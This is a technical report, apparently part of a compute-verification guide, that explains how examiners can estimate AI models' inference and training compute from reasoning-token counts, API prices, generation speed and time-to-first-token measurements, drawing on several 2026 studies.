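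Response times are noisy, however. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, recorded times between 2.7 and 122 seconds for mathematics questions sent to OpenAI's own GPT-4o service. They treat response time only as supporting evidence, because server load, routing and network conditions affect it. The check can show that a count is suspiciously high, but it can't show that a count is too low, because a slow response may have spent time in a queue.

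### Incentives, and what is known about misreporting

The following argument is reasoning from incentives, not evidence about any company's conduct.

A provider earns more if it overcounts reasoning tokens. In the six-cent sample call described earlier, a 20% overcount would add about one cent, or 17% of the bill. Overcounting would also make a low training-compute figure more believable, because an examiner would attribute more of the model's score to inference. A provider that wanted to stay below the EU threshold would therefore have two reasons to overcount. But false billing carries legal and reputational risks, and customers might leave for a model that appears cheaper per task.

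Undercounting reasoning tokens would help a provider that wanted to exaggerate its training compute, because the model would seem to achieve its score with little reasoning. But the provider would lose revenue unless it raised its prices. If it halved its reported reasoning counts and doubled its output price, it would collect the same amount for reasoning, but customers could notice that visible answers cost twice as much, since the same price applies to reasoning and visible tokens.

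The known billing problems don't show that any model developer has misreported its reasoning tokens. The clearest discrepancies involve services that resell access to other companies' models. Lin and colleagues tested ten of these services, and two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more for GPT-4o than their own token counts and published prices implied. OpenAI's own charges matched exactly. The discrepancies were in the resellers' charges rather than their token counts, and GPT-4o doesn't produce hidden reasoning tokens.

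Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 15 third-party services in *The More It Says, the More You Pay* and flagged seven whose answers looked artificially lengthened. Their audit assumes the token counts are accurate, and they warn that a flag does not prove misconduct.

Developers have also made billing mistakes. Business Today's *Anthropic, OpenAI customers overbilled by $1.7 million due to billing errors* (2026) reports an estimate of the overcharges, but a bill can be wrong even when the token count is right. According to The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026), OpenAI admitted in November 2026 that it had deducted too little from most users' allowances during the launch week of GPT-6.2.

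No one has proven that a developer reported a false count, but this is only weak reassurance, because a false count of hidden tokens would be hard to detect. If the incentives do affect reported counts, the counts are more likely to be too high than too low. An examiner who suspects that a developer has understated its training compute can account for a possible overcount by repeating the calculation with a lower number, such as the 4,000 tokens that the elapsed time allows in the example above.

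## How do token counts and cost per task translate into computation?

To turn a token count into FLOP, an examiner multiplies it by the work the model does for each token. As in the forward pass of training, that is about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so:

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens generated

The token counts in the following example are real, but the model sizes are invented. In the first version of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen and colleagues show two correct answers to the same AIME question. Gemini 3 Flash generated 12,335 tokens, including 11,749 of reasoning. GPT-5.2 generated 1,023, including 461 of reasoning. (The caption says 562, but the labels in the figure show that this is the length of the answer.) Google and OpenAI don't publish active parameter counts, so outsiders have to guess them. Suppose a small model with 40 billion active parameters wrote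 the long response and a large model with 300 billion wrote the short one:

2 × (40 × 10⁹) × 12,335 ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

2 × (300 × 10⁹) × 1,023 ≈ 6.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

The small model generated 12 times as many tokens as the large model but did only 1.6 times as much computation. If it had 20 billion active parameters, it would have needed 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, less than the large model used.

Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, estimated the FLOP per question for 19 open models. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often matched the accuracy of models with more than 30 billion by reasoning for longer, and still used less computation.

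### The prompt and the attention term

The model also has to read the prompt, which takes about as much work per token as generating text. Then there is attention, the operation that relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Its cost per token rises as the text gets longer, so the total grows roughly with the square of the length. A compact version of Prucs and colleagues' formula is:

inference compute ≈ 2N(P + G) + 4dL(P² + GP + G(G + 1)/2)

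N is the number of active parameters, P the number of prompt tokens and G the number of generated tokens. L is the number of attention layers, and d is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside a layer.

For the invented pair of models, we assume a prompt of 150 tokens. We also assume that the small model has 60 layers and a width of 7,500, and that the large model has 100 layers and a width of 16,000.

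| Computation (10¹⁴ FLOP) | Small model, 12,335 tokens | Large model, 1,023 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Generating, 2NG | 9.9 | 6.1 |
| Reading the prompt, 2NP | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Attention | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| Total | 11.4 | 7.1 |

The ratio is still 1.6, but only because the corrections happen to cancel. Attention adds more computation to the long response, and processing the prompt adds more to the large model.

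When reasoning is much longer, attention can take up most of the computation. If the prompt is short, attention requires as much computation as everything else once G reaches about N / (dL), which is 89,000 tokens for the small model. At 100,000 tokens, the short formula would capture less than half of the computation. Mixture-of-experts models can reach that point sooner because they have few active parameters for their width and depth. Some designs avoid this by replacing attention layers with Mamba layers, whose computation grows only in proportion to length.

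Speculative decoding adds computation because the large model checks drafted tokens that it then rejects. An examiner who knows the number of active parameters but not the rest of the design can use the short formula for responses of a few thousand tokens, but for very long responses the formula gives only a minimum.

### Tasks with many calls

When a model uses tools, it can read far more text than it writes. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a results page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens for one run of the firm's Intelligence Index, or about 100 input tokens for every output token. Much of the input in such tasks is earlier conversation, which the customer's program resends with every call and the server can usually take from its cache.

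The estimate depends heavily on how much of the input was cached. If the cache supplied 99% of the input, the model would read 283 million new tokens, which takes about as much computation as generating the output. At 95%, reading would take about five times as much computation as generating. The examiner therefore needs the cached count from each usage record, and should apply the 2N rule only to output and uncached input.

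Published token totals can also mislead. When models use tools, *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of research-level physics problems, reports reasoning and output tokens only for the final round and counts text generated in earlier rounds as input. Using the published output figure in the formula would therefore underestimate the computation.

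Prucs and colleagues found that 97% of the models they tested used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones. A model's average token count on a hard benchmark therefore partly reflects how often the model fails, and doesn't apply to an easier benchmark.

### Why cost is not computation

Cost per task is the price per token times the number of tokens, summed over all calls. For the AIME question, GPT-5.2's output cost 1.4 cents at $14 per million tokens, and Gemini 3 Flash's cost 3.7 cents at $3 per million. Gemini's response was 12 times as long but cost only 2.6 times as much, and we can't infer the difference in computation from either ratio.

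Even a seller with no profit margin would charge different prices for the same computation. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, calculate the cost of running a model on one's own machines:

cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × system cost per second / tokens per second

A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips costs an estimated $0.00633 a second, averaged over five years. If it generated 10,000 tokens a second, a million tokens would cost $0.63. At 1,000 tokens a second, they would cost $6.33, even though the model does the same arithmetic for each token.

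Speed depends heavily on batch size, the number of requests the chips process together. In a large batch, the chips load the weights from memory once and use them for many customers. A server with few customers spreads its cost over fewer tokens. Newer chips also change the calculation because they can do more operations per dollar.

The price also varies with the service level, as in OpenAI's batch and fast modes. ModelIndex.ai's *Gemini 4 Neon API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price tracker, lists the model's output price per million tokens as $7.50 for "flex" service, $15 for standard and $27 for priority. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. Neither Google nor Anthropic describes these options as different models, so the computation per token is probably roughly the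 same at every price.

Promotions can also change the cost per task without any change in computation. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives a cost of $1.99 per task with a 50% launch discount and $3.98 without it. An examiner who recorded the cost during the promotion and again after it ended might mistakenly think that the model had started to reason twice as much.

Caching reduces computation, but the discount for it is a business decision. OpenAI charged $1.00 per million cached input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $0.40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a cut of 60%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The other token prices fell by only 20%. The cost of a task with a lot of repeated context would therefore fall much more than the cost of a single question, even if the model did the same computation.

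Competition can move prices further than any of these. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price of reasoning models fell from 83 times that of other models to 0.51 times within two quarters, after DeepSeek released its open R1 model. The paper attributes the fall mainly to competition, though some of it may reflect cheaper models joining the comparison.

### The price reversal study

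Chen and colleagues tested how often a reasoning model with a lower list price than another model costs more to use. They gave eight models the same questions and compared their total bills with their list prices. To rank the models by list price, they added the input price to the output price.

The revised version of the study, from May 2026, compares eight models on 12 tasks in areas such as mathematics, science, coding and tool use. The models form 28 pairs, and comparing each pair on every task gives 336 comparisons. In 32% of them, the model with the lower list price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its total bill was 38% higher.

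The first version, from March, found reversals in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%) across nine tasks. It didn't include tasks in which a model takes many turns, where costs can also diverge because one model may take ten times as many turns as another. The set of models also changed, so the higher percentage doesn't show that reversals became more common between March and May.

The first version's totals show how price and length offset each other:

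| Model | Output price per million tokens | Reasoning tokens (millions) | Cost of reasoning | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $25 | 24.2 | $605 | $768 |
| GPT-5.2 | $14 | 34.1 | $477 | $527 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $12 | 91.9 | $1,103 | $1,169 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3 | 208.7 | $626 | $643 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3 | 91.6 | $275 | $290 |

Gemini 3 Flash generated 8.6 times as many reasoning tokens as Claude Opus 4.6 at about an eighth of the price per token, and its total bill was only 16% lower.

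To test whether reasoning caused the reversals, Chen and colleagues set the price of reasoning tokens to zero and ranked the models again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, it is:

τ = 1 − 2 × (reversed pairs / all pairs)

With reasoning included, an average of 6.1 of the 28 pairs were reversed on each task, and τ averaged 0.563. Without it, the average fell to 1.8 reversals and τ rose to 0.873. These figures, from the first version, are strong evidence that differences in the amount of reasoning caused most of the reversals on those tasks.

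In the most extreme result, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, despite a lower list price. But the researchers ran Haiku without extended reasoning. Compared with GPT-5.2, which did reason, Gemini cost 6.2 times as much, which is still a large reversal of the list-price order. The researchers also ran each model at only one effort setting and didn't consider whether the answers were correct.

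In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 answer 30 AIME questions five times with the effort setting at "high" and five times with no setting specified. Anthropic's documentation gives "high" as the default, so both versions should have behaved alike. The calls that specified it cost 8.0 cents on average and the others 7.0 cents, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.2 to 2.0 cents and no clear difference in accuracy. Each "high" call entered the queue before its counterpart, which may have contributed to the cost difference, but an examiner should still send identical requests instead of relying on the documented default.

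### Prices fall quickly at a fixed score

Costs measured on different dates are especially hard to compare. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined benchmark results and token counts from Epoch AI with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × time

Here s is the score as a fraction, and β₂ measures how quickly the cost changes at a fixed score. Among models that offered the best scores for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year.

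Only part of this fall came from models needing less computation. To estimate that part, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, because many companies can host them and so have less room for high margins. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed about a 3-fold fall per year to better algorithms. The estimate assumes that these companies charge close to their costs.

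Suppose two models get the same score, and an examiner has a May price for one and a November price for the other. At the rates above, the later model would cost 2.2 to 3.2 times less, but better algorithms would account for a factor of only about 1.7. Treating the whole price difference as a difference in computation would exaggerate the later model's efficiency.

No single correction works for every model, because the rate at which prices fall varies with the score. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of 1.7. The cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as developers built larger models that reasoned for longer. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending on inference.

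### Current costs per task

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October. The index combines nine evaluations, including coding, scientific research and office work, and reports an average cost per task. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm uses the token counts reported by providers and its own measurements of how often each model's input comes from the cache. If providers misreported hidden tokens, these costs would be wrong too.

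These results are from October and November 2026:

| Model and effort setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 65 | $26.54 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, xhigh | 61 | $6.44 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 60 | $7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

Cost per task is most informative about computation when the model stays the same. Claude Opus 5.5 costs ten times as much per task at max effort as at low effort, with the same parameters and prices. Most of that increase must come from processing more tokens, although the mix of cached input, new input and output may also change.

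One model can cost less per task than another but use more computation. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon costs 17% less per task than Carbon and has 25% lower token prices, but generates about 15% more output tokens. If the two models have the same number of active parameters, Neon uses more computation to generate its output.

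Anthropic charges 20% less per token for Claude Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, but the cost per task rose from $13.04 to $26.54. If the mix of tokens stayed the same, Fable 5.2 processed about 2.5 times as many tokens per task.

Costs from different versions of the index aren't comparable either. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task on version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), and $6.24 on version 5. The model and its list prices were the same, but the tasks had changed.

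GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at about 15% of the cost per task. Most of that saving comes from Sol's token prices, which are a fifth of Astra's. If Sol is cheaper because it has fewer active parameters, it also does much less computation, but OpenAI could have set the same price by accepting a lower margin.

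## Do price and speed reveal how large a model is?

The formulas for inference compute require the number of active parameters, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish. Outsiders try to infer it from the price and speed of tokens, which every customer can see. Both depend on the model's size, because a larger model needs more hardware for each token, but how the provider runs the model can matter just as much.

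### Why size limits speed

Chips keep a model's weights in memory. To generate one token, they have to read every active weight from memory and use it in the calculation. When a server handles only a few requests, the reading takes far longer than the arithmetic, so the speed depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chips can read each second. If each pass through the weights produces one token, then:

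active bytes per token ≈ effective memory bandwidth / tokens per second

Suppose a server reads 4.2 terabytes a second and a response arrives at 60 tokens a second:

4.2 × 10¹² / 60 = 70 × 10⁹ bytes, or 70 GB

The number of parameters that fit in a given amount of memory depends on how precisely the provider stores each one. 70 GB holds 70 billion parameters at 8 bits (one byte) each, or 140 billion at 4 bits. Customers usually don't know the precision, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2 even if both measurements are perfect.

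Outsiders don't know the effective bandwidth either. An estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 that circulated online in 2026 inferred it from an open model on the same hosting service, Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 5.1 billion active parameters at about 4 bits each, and Bedrock served it at 1,748 tokens a second. That implies a bandwidth of 1,748 × 5.1 billion × 0.5 bytes, or about 4.5 terabytes a second. Bedrock served Opus 4.5 at about 57 tokens a second, which at the same bandwidth implies 78 GB of active weights. That would be 78 billion parameters at 8 bits or 155 billion at 4 bits.

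The estimate rests on the weak assumption that both models had the same bandwidth. Providers split large models across several chips, which read their shares of the weights at the same time. If Amazon gave Opus eight times the bandwidth it gave the much smaller gpt-oss, the estimate would rise to about 620 GB.

Even when the hardware is known, chips may fall far short of their rated bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describe a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips and a total memory bandwidth of 64 terabytes a second. GLM-5, an open model, needs about 21 GB of weights per token at 4 bits, so if bandwidth were the only limit, the server could generate about 3,000 tokens a second. Real systems are far slower because the chips lose time starting and synchronising thousands of small programs.

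At 8 bits, the model must read about 42 GB from memory per token, and specialised software reached 494 tokens a second on such a server. An outsider who divided the server's rated bandwidth by that speed would estimate 130 GB per token, about three times the true figure. The best result with conventional software at the same precision was 136 tokens a second, which would make the model look even larger.

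### Speculative decoding and batching

With speculative decoding, the large model can accept several drafted tokens in each pass, so the formula becomes:

bytes read per pass ≈ effective bandwidth × tokens accepted per pass / tokens per second

If the model in the first example accepted an average of 2.5 tokens per pass, it would need only 24 passes a second to deliver 60 tokens. Each pass would read 175 GB rather than 70 GB. An examiner who didn't know about the drafting would underestimate the model's size by a factor of 2.5.

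Batching usually has the opposite effect. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX and previously worked on Google's AI chips, sets out a simple model of it. A pass takes at least as long as the slower of two operations:

compute time = batch size × active parameters / multiplications per second

memory time = (bytes of weights + batch size × context length × cached bytes per token) / bandwidth

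The cached bytes store the model's representation of the earlier text, and attention reads them again for every new token. Customers send different texts, so the chips have to read a separate cache for each request.

The memory equation uses the model's total weights. Each token uses only part of a mixture-of-experts model, but hundreds of requests processed together will use nearly all of it, so the chips have to read almost the whole model on every pass.

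The following example uses an invented model with 800 billion parameters, 100 billion active, each stored at 8 bits. Its server has an effective bandwidth of 48 terabytes a second. The large batches contain 500 requests, and the long texts are 200,000 tokens each. Each token takes 2 kilobytes of cache.

| How the provider runs the model | Data read per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Size from the simple formula |
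|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 100 GB | 480 | 100 GB |
| Large batch, short texts | 800 GB | 60 | 800 GB |
| Large batch, long texts | 1,000 GB | 48 | 1,000 GB |
| Large batch, short texts, 2.5 tokens accepted per pass | 800 GB | 150 | 320 GB |

The true active size is 100 GB in every row, but the simple formula gives 100 GB only for a single request. Pope explains that serving one request at a time can cost up to a thousand times as much per token as using a large batch, so few providers would do it at ordinary prices.

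Pope calculates that memory time and compute time are equal at a batch size of about 300 × total parameters / active parameters. For a model that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time, that is about 2,400 requests. With larger batches, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the bandwidth formula no longer applies.

Pope also gives a reason to distrust size estimates based on speeds near 60 tokens a second. Providers want to fill the chips' memory with weights and caches and read all of it once per pass. That takes about 15 milliseconds on Nvidia's Rubin chips, which read 288 GB at 20 terabytes a second, and about 20 milliseconds on many earlier generations. A pass every 15 to 20 milliseconds gives 50 to 67 tokens a second without speculative decoding. If a provider does this, the bandwidth formula gives the hardware's memory capacity, whatever the size of the model.

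Fast modes also distort size estimates. The podcast cites some that deliver tokens 2.5 times as fast for 6 times the price. The higher speed would make the model look 2.5 times smaller, while the higher price would make it look larger. In one SemiAnalysis test, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second.

### Estimates based on price

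In December 2024 Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used price and speed together. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, compared GPT-4o with its predecessors:

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | Not given |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | Up to about 55 |
| GPT-4o | $10 | 100 to 150 |

Erdil then used an internal Epoch model to calculate how cheaply and quickly a provider could run smaller versions of GPT-4 on Nvidia H200 chips, assuming $3 per chip-hour. A version about an eighth of the size seemed to match GPT-4o's price and speed, allowing for a reasonable markup. Erdil assumed that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed, and so estimated that GPT-4o has around 200 billion. He warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of 2, giving a range of 100 to 400 billion.

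Erdil guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and more expensive, had about 400 billion parameters. These estimates are now dated, and he expected the next generation of models to be at least as large as GPT-4.

A more recent attempt used price alone. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, took prices and sizes from a public database of about 276 models in April 2026. They fitted power laws to the models with known parameter counts and used them to estimate the others. Over the whole period, the fitted curve explained 46% of the variation. The correlation between size and input price rose from 0.38 for models released in 2024 to 0.80 for those released in 2026, so the approach looks more promising than it once did. The estimates themselves are less encouraging:

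| Model | Input price per million tokens | Estimated parameters (trillions) | Range (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | 1.6 | 0.2 to 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | 74 | 10 to 530 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 11 | 4 to 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 46 | 14 to 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21.00 | 144,560 | 20,302 to 1,029,328 |

Premoli and colleagues call the last estimate "likely inaccurate", because no other model in their data was nearly as expensive. The problem affects other models too, because prices rise more slowly than size, so working backwards from price to size magnifies every difference in price. Their estimates imply that doubling the price quadruples the estimated size for 2026 models and multiplies it by about 8 for 2025 models.

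GPT-5.2 comes out much larger than GPT-5.4 despite its lower price because it was released in December 2025, so its size was estimated from the 2025 curve. On the 2026 curve, the same price would give about 5.6 trillion parameters instead of 74 trillion. Commercial discounts would also distort the estimate. If OpenAI offered a model only at its half-price batch rate, the 2026 curve would give a quarter of the size that the full price implies.

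The price estimate for Opus 4.6 is also hard to reconcile with the bandwidth estimate for Opus 4.5, and at least one of them must be badly wrong. The price estimate presumably covers all parameters, and the bandwidth estimate only active ones. If both were right, Opus 4.6 would have roughly 300 to 600 times as many total parameters as Opus 4.5, the version before it, has active ones. The ratio of total to active parameters in DeepSeek-V3, an open mixture-of-experts model, is about 19.

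Open models provide a better test, because their sizes are public and many companies host them. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted models between October and December 2025. Price did not rise steadily with total parameters, and models with similar numbers of active parameters had different prices. For popular models, most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's own price, which suggests they copied that price instead of calculating one from their costs.

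Speeds varied much more. For DeepSeek-V3.2, sending requests to faster hosts raised the average speed by about 90% over DeepSeek's own service. If the hosts had equal bandwidth, the bandwidth formula would therefore give two sizes for the same model, differing by almost a factor of 2. Several of the researchers work for a company that sells this kind of routing, so they have an interest in showing large differences between hosts. They have less to gain from their finding that size doesn't determine price.

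Pope is more optimistic about prices, because competition should push them towards costs. Solmaz (2026), in *Write-up of Reiner Pope's Lecture*, sets out his example. Gemini 3.1 costs 50% more per token when the context exceeds 200,000 tokens. Pope assumes that the surcharge starts where reading the cache begins to take longer than the arithmetic. Setting the two times equal gives:

cached bytes per token ≈ active parameters / (300 × context length)

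A model with 100 billion active parameters would need 1.7 kilobytes of cache per token to fit the surcharge, which is plausible for a real design. But the 100 billion is Pope's assumption. A model with 200 billion active parameters and 3.3 kilobytes of cache per token would fit equally well, so the price page reveals at best the ratio of cache per token to active parameters, both of which are unknown.

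### Total and active parameters

Mixture-of-experts models complicate all of these methods because price and speed partly reflect total parameters, while the formulas for compute need active parameters. A week after Erdil's article, Epoch AI published a follow-up on this problem. It asks how large a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, would have to be to make the same demands on hardware as GPT-4:

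| Demand on the hardware | Size of the equivalent dense model |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 275 billion |
| Attention | 300 billion |
| Number of layers, which run one after another | 400 billion |
| Communication between chips | 635 billion |
| Reading weights from memory | 1.8 trillion |

When GPT-4 reads a prompt or generates text slowly in large batches, arithmetic is the main cost, and the model behaves like a dense model with 275 billion parameters. Memory and communication matter more for fast generation, and Epoch's weighted average of these factors gives about 950 billion parameters. The same model can therefore look more than three times as large in a fast service as in a slow one.

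Epoch concludes that speed is probably a better guide to total parameters than to active ones, but a compute check depends on the active count. A model with a trillion total parameters would have about 150 billion active if it used the same share as GPT-4, and about 53 billion if it used the same share as DeepSeek-V3. Inference compute per token would differ by a factor of almost 3 between the two cases.

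Knowledge tests have the same limitation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its recall of obscure facts, to within about a factor of 3 either way. Its results also follow total parameters more closely than active ones.

### Epoch's latency study

Epoch AI measured how the time to first token changes with prompt length, instead of relying on a single price or generation speed. It wanted to know why OpenAI charges a higher rate for prompts above 272,000 tokens on the GPT-5.6 models while Anthropic charges the same rate at every length. It tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, all with reasoning turned off.

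A model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so a long prompt keeps the chips busy with arithmetic. Most of the time to first token for a long prompt is spent on this processing, which can take many seconds. The network and the generation of the first output token add much less delay.

Each request had four parts:

1. A fixed opening of about 2,050 tokens, which the server had already cached.
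2. A 16-digit number that changed with every request.
3. A long extract from public-domain books, which brought the prompt to the intended length.
4. An instruction to answer immediately with the word "OK".

The changing number stopped the server from reusing its work on the book extract. Epoch added the cached opening to reduce noise. In tests of Sonnet 5 with 250,000-token prompts, it cut the typical deviation from 0.35 to 0.11 seconds. Epoch suspects this happened because the cached opening caused the provider to send every request to the same group of machines.

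Prompts ranged from 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. The researchers sent 262 requests one at a time, in blocks that included each length once in random order. If the service slowed down for a few minutes, the delay would affect short and long prompts alike. They fitted this curve to the results:

time to first token = α + βx + γx²

Here x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. The constant α covers fixed delays, β covers work that grows in proportion to length, and γ covers work that grows with the square of the length. The fit also included an adjustment for each block. Epoch later ran the same test on GPT-6 Astra.

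| Model | α | β | γ | 95% interval for γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.65 | 5.54 | 8.03 | 6.82 to 9.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 11.57 | 10.42 | 8.97 to 13.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 13.12 | −0.21 | −1.22 to 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.80 | 20.36 | 1.58 | −6.30 to 9.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.48 | 20.48 | 11.63 | 8.62 to 16.24 |

The OpenAI models take more time per added token as the prompt grows. Adding 10,000 tokens to a 100,000-token prompt delays Terra's answer by 0.07 seconds, but adding them to a million-token prompt delays it by 0.22 seconds. For Sonnet 5, the delay is about 0.13 seconds at either length. By the fitted curves, Terra answers sooner than Sonnet at 100,000 tokens (1.3 seconds against 1.8), but at 850,000 tokens both take about 11 seconds.

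Queues and network problems can make a response late but never early, so a few slow responses to long prompts could create a false curve. Epoch therefore analysed the four original models with three methods:

- The main fit used a Student-t distribution, which gives unusually slow responses less influence.
- A stochastic-frontier model assumed that every request had some extra delay, which could only be positive.
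- A spike-plus-contention model allowed some requests to have no extra delay at all.

All three showed strong curvature for Terra and Sol and little or none for Sonnet. The evidence for Opus is much weaker. Its best estimate is close to a straight line, but its interval for γ includes Terra's 8.03, so the data can't rule out that Opus curves as much as Terra.

### What the curves say about size

Epoch interprets the curves as evidence about architecture. The squared term comes from attention, and developers can shrink it by letting only some layers attend to the whole text or by limiting how many earlier tokens each layer considers. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, for example, use full attention in one of every four layers and a less compute-intensive kind in the other three, which cuts the squared term by a factor of 4. Sonnet's straight line suggests that Anthropic did something similar.

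The curves don't reveal size. If arithmetic takes up most of the reading time, β is roughly the work per token divided by the speed of the hardware:

β ≈ 2 × active parameters × 10⁶ / FLOP per second

Sonnet's β of 13.1 seconds would fit a model with 100 billion active parameters on hardware achieving 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. It would fit one with 50 billion equally well if Anthropic used half as much hardware. Sol's β is about twice Terra's, so Sol may have twice as many active parameters, but only if OpenAI runs both on equally fast systems.

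Changes in response time between versions are just as ambiguous. GPT-6.1 Sol took 1.0 second longer than GPT-6 Sol to respond to a 50,000-token prompt but was 2.3 seconds faster at 850,000 tokens, and its γ was 59% lower. OpenAI may have changed the model's attention mechanism, the way it serves the model, or both.

Timing gives a better estimate of a model's size when an examiner can calibrate it on similar models and hardware. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the number of layers and parameters in open models, with an average error of roughly 50% for models above 3 billion parameters. The largest model they tested had 30 billion parameters, and one model family needed a separate calibration. They haven't tested the timing method across the varied hardware and software that commercial providers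 use.

### From size to training compute

Even a perfect estimate of active parameters would leave half of the training calculation blank. Suppose an examiner knew that a model had exactly 100 billion. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per training token:

- 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- 40 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP falls between them, at about 17 trillion tokens. Price and speed can't show whether a model's training passed the threshold, because training on more text doesn't change the number of weights the chips have to read.

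The true range may be wider. Llama 3 405B's training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies about 16 trillion training tokens. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the Chinchilla rule, which gives the best performance for a fixed amount of training compute, would call for only about 2 trillion tokens, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Pope cites a rumour that leading developers now use about 150 trillion tokens, which for a model of the same size would take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 75 times as much.

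Developers have good reason to train far beyond the Chinchilla amount, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run for millions of customers. Pope suggests that the total cost is lowest when a developer spends about the same on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. If so, reinforcement learning would roughly double the training compute and, like longer pretraining, would not change the model's size.

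Uncertainty about model size adds to the uncertainty about training data. If the estimate of 100 billion parameters could be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, and the training data could be anywhere from 10 to 40 trillion tokens, then pretraining compute could range from 3 × 10²⁴ to 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 16-fold difference.

A size estimate is more useful for testing an extreme claim. Suppose a developer said it had spent 10²⁷ FLOP on pretraining a model estimated to have 100 billion active parameters. It would have needed about 1,700 trillion tokens of training data, 11 times the rumoured figure. Even if the model were twice as large as estimated, the developer would still have to explain a requirement more than five times that figure.

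## What does a curve of accuracy against tokens show?

An examiner can learn little about a model's training from its price and speed, so has to go back to its scores. Testing a reasoning model at several reasoning lengths helps to separate what it learned in training from what the extra reasoning adds. The results form an accuracy-versus-token curve, which plots the share of questions the model gets right against the average number of tokens it uses per question.

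The token axis is usually logarithmic. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens takes up as much width as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

### How to make a curve

On a closed model, the simplest method is to run the same questions at each effort setting and record the billed tokens. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), a study of how models read diagrams, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 5,300 tokens per call at low effort, 13,900 at medium and 28,600 at high on one type of problem. On another type, it averaged 1,400, 2,200 and 8,800 at the same settings, so a token count can't be inferred from the name of the setting alone.

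Models that accept a target in tokens match it only loosely. *Do Thought Streams Matter?* (2026) tested models on video scenes. Gemini 2.5 Flash used 105 tokens of a 128-token budget, and the smaller Flash Lite used 366 of 512 and 718 of 1,024.

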